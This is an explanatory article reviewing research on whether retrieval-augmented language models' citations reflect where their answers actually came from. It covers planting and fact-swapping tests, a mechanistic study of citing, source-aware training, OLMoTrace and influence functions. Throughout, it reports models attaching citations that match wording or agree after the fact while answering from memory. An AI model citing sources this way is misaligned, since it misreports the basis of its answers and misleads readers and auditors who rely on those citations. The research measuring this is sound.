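Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites passages for their evidence or merely for wording that matches the answer. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. They then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. The added phrase was not evidence for the answer, so it gave a faithful model no reason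 to cite that passage.

The phrase appeared again in 63–70% of answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

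The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because the researchers selected passages the model already cited, 100% of them appeared somewhere in the answer's citations without planting. After planting, 79–90% appeared in the new answer's citations, which doesn't show that planting attracted the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, the effect was 11–20%.

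The effect for relevant passages that the model had not cited was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and rules for choosing the phrase. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear.

They ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web questions. The test could have detected a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally would.

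Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a weakness in the planting test. Once the words are in the passage, the model could be citing it because it takes the instruction to answer from the passages literally. The model may also have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong number. The test is therefore good evidence that citations follow wording but weak evidence that the answers came from the weights.

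### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct test is to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model gives the false value if it used the passages and repeats the original if it answered from memory. In one case, the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

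Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. The rate generally rose with size among the five Qwen models, but Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

The result depends on how far the researchers moved the date:

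| Change to the date | Qwen 2.5 7B, from memory | Qwen 2.5 14B, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an absurd date is good judgement, so the top row is the best estimate of ordinary behaviour. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model did something more useful by repeating the false value and adding that the source looked wrong. The measurement is also easy to get wrong. An early version of the test left the original dates visible in the passages' titles, which more than doubled the rate for the 7B model.

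Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims from memory with entailment models, which did no better than chance. A good checker should have rejected those claims, because the edited passages no longer contained the value in the answer. The researchers explain the failure by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That explanation applies to ordinary answers but not to this test. In ordinary answers, the passage and the model's weights hold the same fact, so comparing the answer with the passage can't show which one it came from.

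The best of ten detection methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. It ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages about 79% of the time, but fewer than half of the claims it flagged as most suspicious came from memory. The method mainly detects claims the model could produce without the passages, and Qwen 7B still followed the edited passages in 191 of 220 such claims.

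### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that produce a citation. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document that contained the answer, and again with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the probability of opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

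Many parts of the network influenced whether the model cited the document. One early step, which linked the name "Uganda" in the document to the same name in the question, had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. When the researchers amplified by 20% the parts that favoured citing, the model added over 90% of the missing citations, and its answers hardly changed.

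Citing can therefore run alongside answering without depending on it, which would explain why a few planted words can change a citation. The study covers one model and very short documents. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much citing and answering overlap.

### Why a fact in the weights has no address

A database can store a source next to each fact, but ordinary training keeps no such record. Each step of training adjusts the weights slightly. In the simplest version, the final weights are

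w = w₀ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where w₀ is the starting point, η is the step size and gₜ is the gradient at step t, which gives the direction in which the weights would make that step's text less probable. Subtracting it makes the text more probable. Each gradient changes a large share of the weights, and later steps change the same weights again. The model keeps only the total, and nobody can recover the separate terms from it.

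Even with a complete log of training, an answer could not be traced to one document. If forty articles report that dorvapine lowers blood pressure, removing any one of them may leave the model's answer unchanged. The answer also depends on text that never mentions dorvapine, from which the model learned what blood pressure is and how people phrase answers about drugs. Researchers have tried three ways to connect answers to documents: training the model to name its sources, searching the training data for matching text, and estimating each document's effect on the output.

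### Training a model to name its sources

Galactica learned to predict the references that authors had placed in their papers. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, wanted a model to name the training document that had taught it a fact. They gave every document an identifier and inserted it into the text, either at the beginning, at the end or after each sentence. They then trained the model on questions z, answers r and identifiers c so as to increase

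log [ P(r | z) × P(c | r, z) ]

The second factor is the probability of the identifier given the question and the answer. The model therefore names a source after it has answered, and the formula allows the answer and the identifier to have different causes.

Khalifa and colleagues used 100,000 artificial documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, so each question had one correct citation. They trained the model to cite some of the documents and tested it on others. They report reasonable accuracy without much harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The training had to include several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order. The model also had to process each document separately, because otherwise it linked identifiers to text from neighbouring documents.

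Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real text in *CitePretrain*, including Wikipedia, web pages and 22,743 arXiv papers. They added fictional documents written after the models' original training. Each document's title served as its identifier, and the models could cite only titles on a fixed list, so they could not invent a source.

Passive indexing, the baseline, adds the document's title at the end of each chunk of text. Active indexing also trains the model on generated questions and answers, in two directions. In the forward direction, the question is about the contents of a named document. In the backward direction, the question draws on two to four related documents, and the answer names the source of each fact. The generated text was about seven times as long as the original corpus.

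The table gives citation precision for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| arXiv papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Active indexing made a large difference, but about two-thirds of the citations for arXiv questions were still wrong. Even without indexing, the model did fairly well on Wikipedia, whose article titles usually name the subject and so are easy to guess. GPT-4.1 gave much better answers to the arXiv questions but had a citation precision of zero. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to the list of titles.

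In further tests on the fictional documents, the actively indexed model named the right title 95.2% of the time when given a whole document, but 54.2% of the time when given only a question and its own answer. A passively indexed model with extra passes through the data scored 74.6% and 6.0%. Repetition had taught it which title follows which document, but not how to use the title when answering a question.

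Huang and colleagues describe several citation errors. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but does not contain the claim. When asked about the end of a basketball season in Copenhagen, it gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article on the city. In an otherwise good answer about why online communities decline, it repeatedly cited a document on the far right in Canada. Guessing from titles does not explain all of the model's correct citations, because about 40% were still correct when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right one did.

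Even a correct title doesn't prove that the answer came from that source. The base model was probably trained on much of Wikipedia before the experiment, so it could take a fact from that earlier training and the title from the later training. The fictional documents avoid this problem because the model could have learned their facts only from them or from examples generated from them. Precision in the main experiment was also lowest on these documents. Larger models did better, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on a corpus of trillions of tokens.

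Naming sources from memory can still be a useful fallback. On the fictional documents, the model answered 31.9% of questions correctly without retrieval. A system that relied on retrieved documents got 62.2% with a good search program but only 19.8% with a poor one.

### Matching output to training text

OLMoTrace searches the training data for the exact words of an answer. Ai2 built it for OLMo, its family of open models, whose training data is public. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

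1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the least probable stretches. It estimates a stretch's probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, so long phrases with rare words rank highest. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
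4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

The training data for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To avoid reading it all for every answer, the developers sort every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. The longest match for a phrase must then be next to where the phrase itself would go in the sorted order. The main search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

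An exact match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the matching document. The same phrase may appear in many other documents, and a model can assemble a common phrase from its parts. A match is also not evidence that a claim is true, because the words "dorvapine lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg" could come from a notice that retracts the claim. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. The program is more useful for finding documents that a person can read. In one example, it links a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle to web pages whose addresses the user can check.

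A missing match proves even less, since a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code. When the researchers renamed variables, each new name broke the match. For longer pieces of code, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. A scientific model that paraphrases a paper would cause the same difficulty.

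Matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgements and found 86% of the matching tokens in its intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning, which could explain much of the difference.

### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence functions estimate a training document's causal effect on a model's output, which is how the output would change if the document had not been in the training data. They do this from the finished model, because retraining the model without each document in turn would take an infeasible amount of computation.

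Let L(z) be the loss on a document z, which is high when the model gives its text a low probability. Assume that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n documents. Removing z then changes the loss on an output y by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(y) and ∇L(z) measure how each loss responds to a small change in each weight. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the final weights. If the result is positive, the output would be less probable without the document.

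Suppose a model has only two weights and H has no effect on the calculation. If the output's gradient is (1, 2) and a document's gradient is (2, 1), the result is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1)/n = 4/n, so the document made the output more probable. A document with the gradient (2, −1) gives (2 − 2)/n = 0, so it had no estimated influence. The formula compares directions of change in the weights and has no term for a document's content.

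The calculation is far harder for a real model. If a model has 32 billion weights, H has about 10²¹ entries. At two bytes per number, a single document's gradient takes 64 gigabytes, and the gradients for OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would take about 200 billion gigabytes. Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable for training data on this scale, which is why they chose exact matching. Other researchers approximate H and compress the gradients, which makes the calculation feasible for larger models but adds error. The formula is also only approximate for large models, because it assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, and developers rarely train them that far.

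The most influential documents may also be of little use as citations. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that the training examples with the most influence on an answer need not contain the fact in question. The overlap between influential examples and those containing the fact grew with the size of the model and the corpus. A plausible reason for the mismatch is redundancy. If forty articles state a fact, each has little influence alone, while a document from which the model learns how to answer that type of question may have more. A reader who follows an accurate influence score could therefore reach a page that does not mention dorvapine.

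### Whether a reader needs the true origin

Some researchers distinguish corroborative citations, which support a claim, from contributive ones, which identify what produced it. They disagree about which kind a system should provide.

The case for checking only whether the source supports the answer starts with what a reader wants to know, such as whether dorvapine lowers blood pressure. That depends on the evidence about dorvapine, not on where the sentence came from. People also cite this way. A kidney specialist may remember a figure from a lecture, then find and cite the trial that reported it, and no reader would object as long as the trial contains the figure. A reader can check support by opening the article, whereas checking the origin requires access to the model or its training data.

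The reading tool built by Kambhamettu and colleagues fits this view. After the system has written an answer, the tool collects excerpts from all the papers the answer cites, whether or not the model used them. Readers still rewrote claims more accurately with it than with a chatbot, though the study did not test whether knowing where the answer came from would have helped further.

The case for citing an answer's true origin is strongest when a system searches for papers that agree with an answer it already has. Suppose that three of twenty trials of dorvapine found a fall of 8 mmHg and the other seventeen found none. A system that recalls the 8 mmHg figure and then searches for a matching paper will find one of the three. The citation fully supports the sentence, but the reader learns almost nothing from it about whether the claim is right, because the system would have found a supporting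 paper either way. Abbas and colleagues similarly say that such a passage lacks "confirmatory power".

An auditor also has to judge answers that nobody has checked yet. If a hospital's assistant doesn't use its documents, its answers may be correct today and wrong after the next change in guidelines, and a high support score will not reveal that risk. Khalifa and colleagues add that copyright and privacy disputes depend on which documents a model learned from, so finding a paper that agrees with the output cannot settle them.

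For someone checking a single claim, it is enough that the cited source supports it, if the system has also searched for evidence against it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the system also needs to know whether its answers come from the sources it cites. If the system retrieves documents, an auditor can test this without access to the model's internals by changing a figure in the documents, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes. This requires one extra answer per claim. The change should be small enough to be plausible, and the auditor has to make it everywhere the figure appears, including titles and abstracts.
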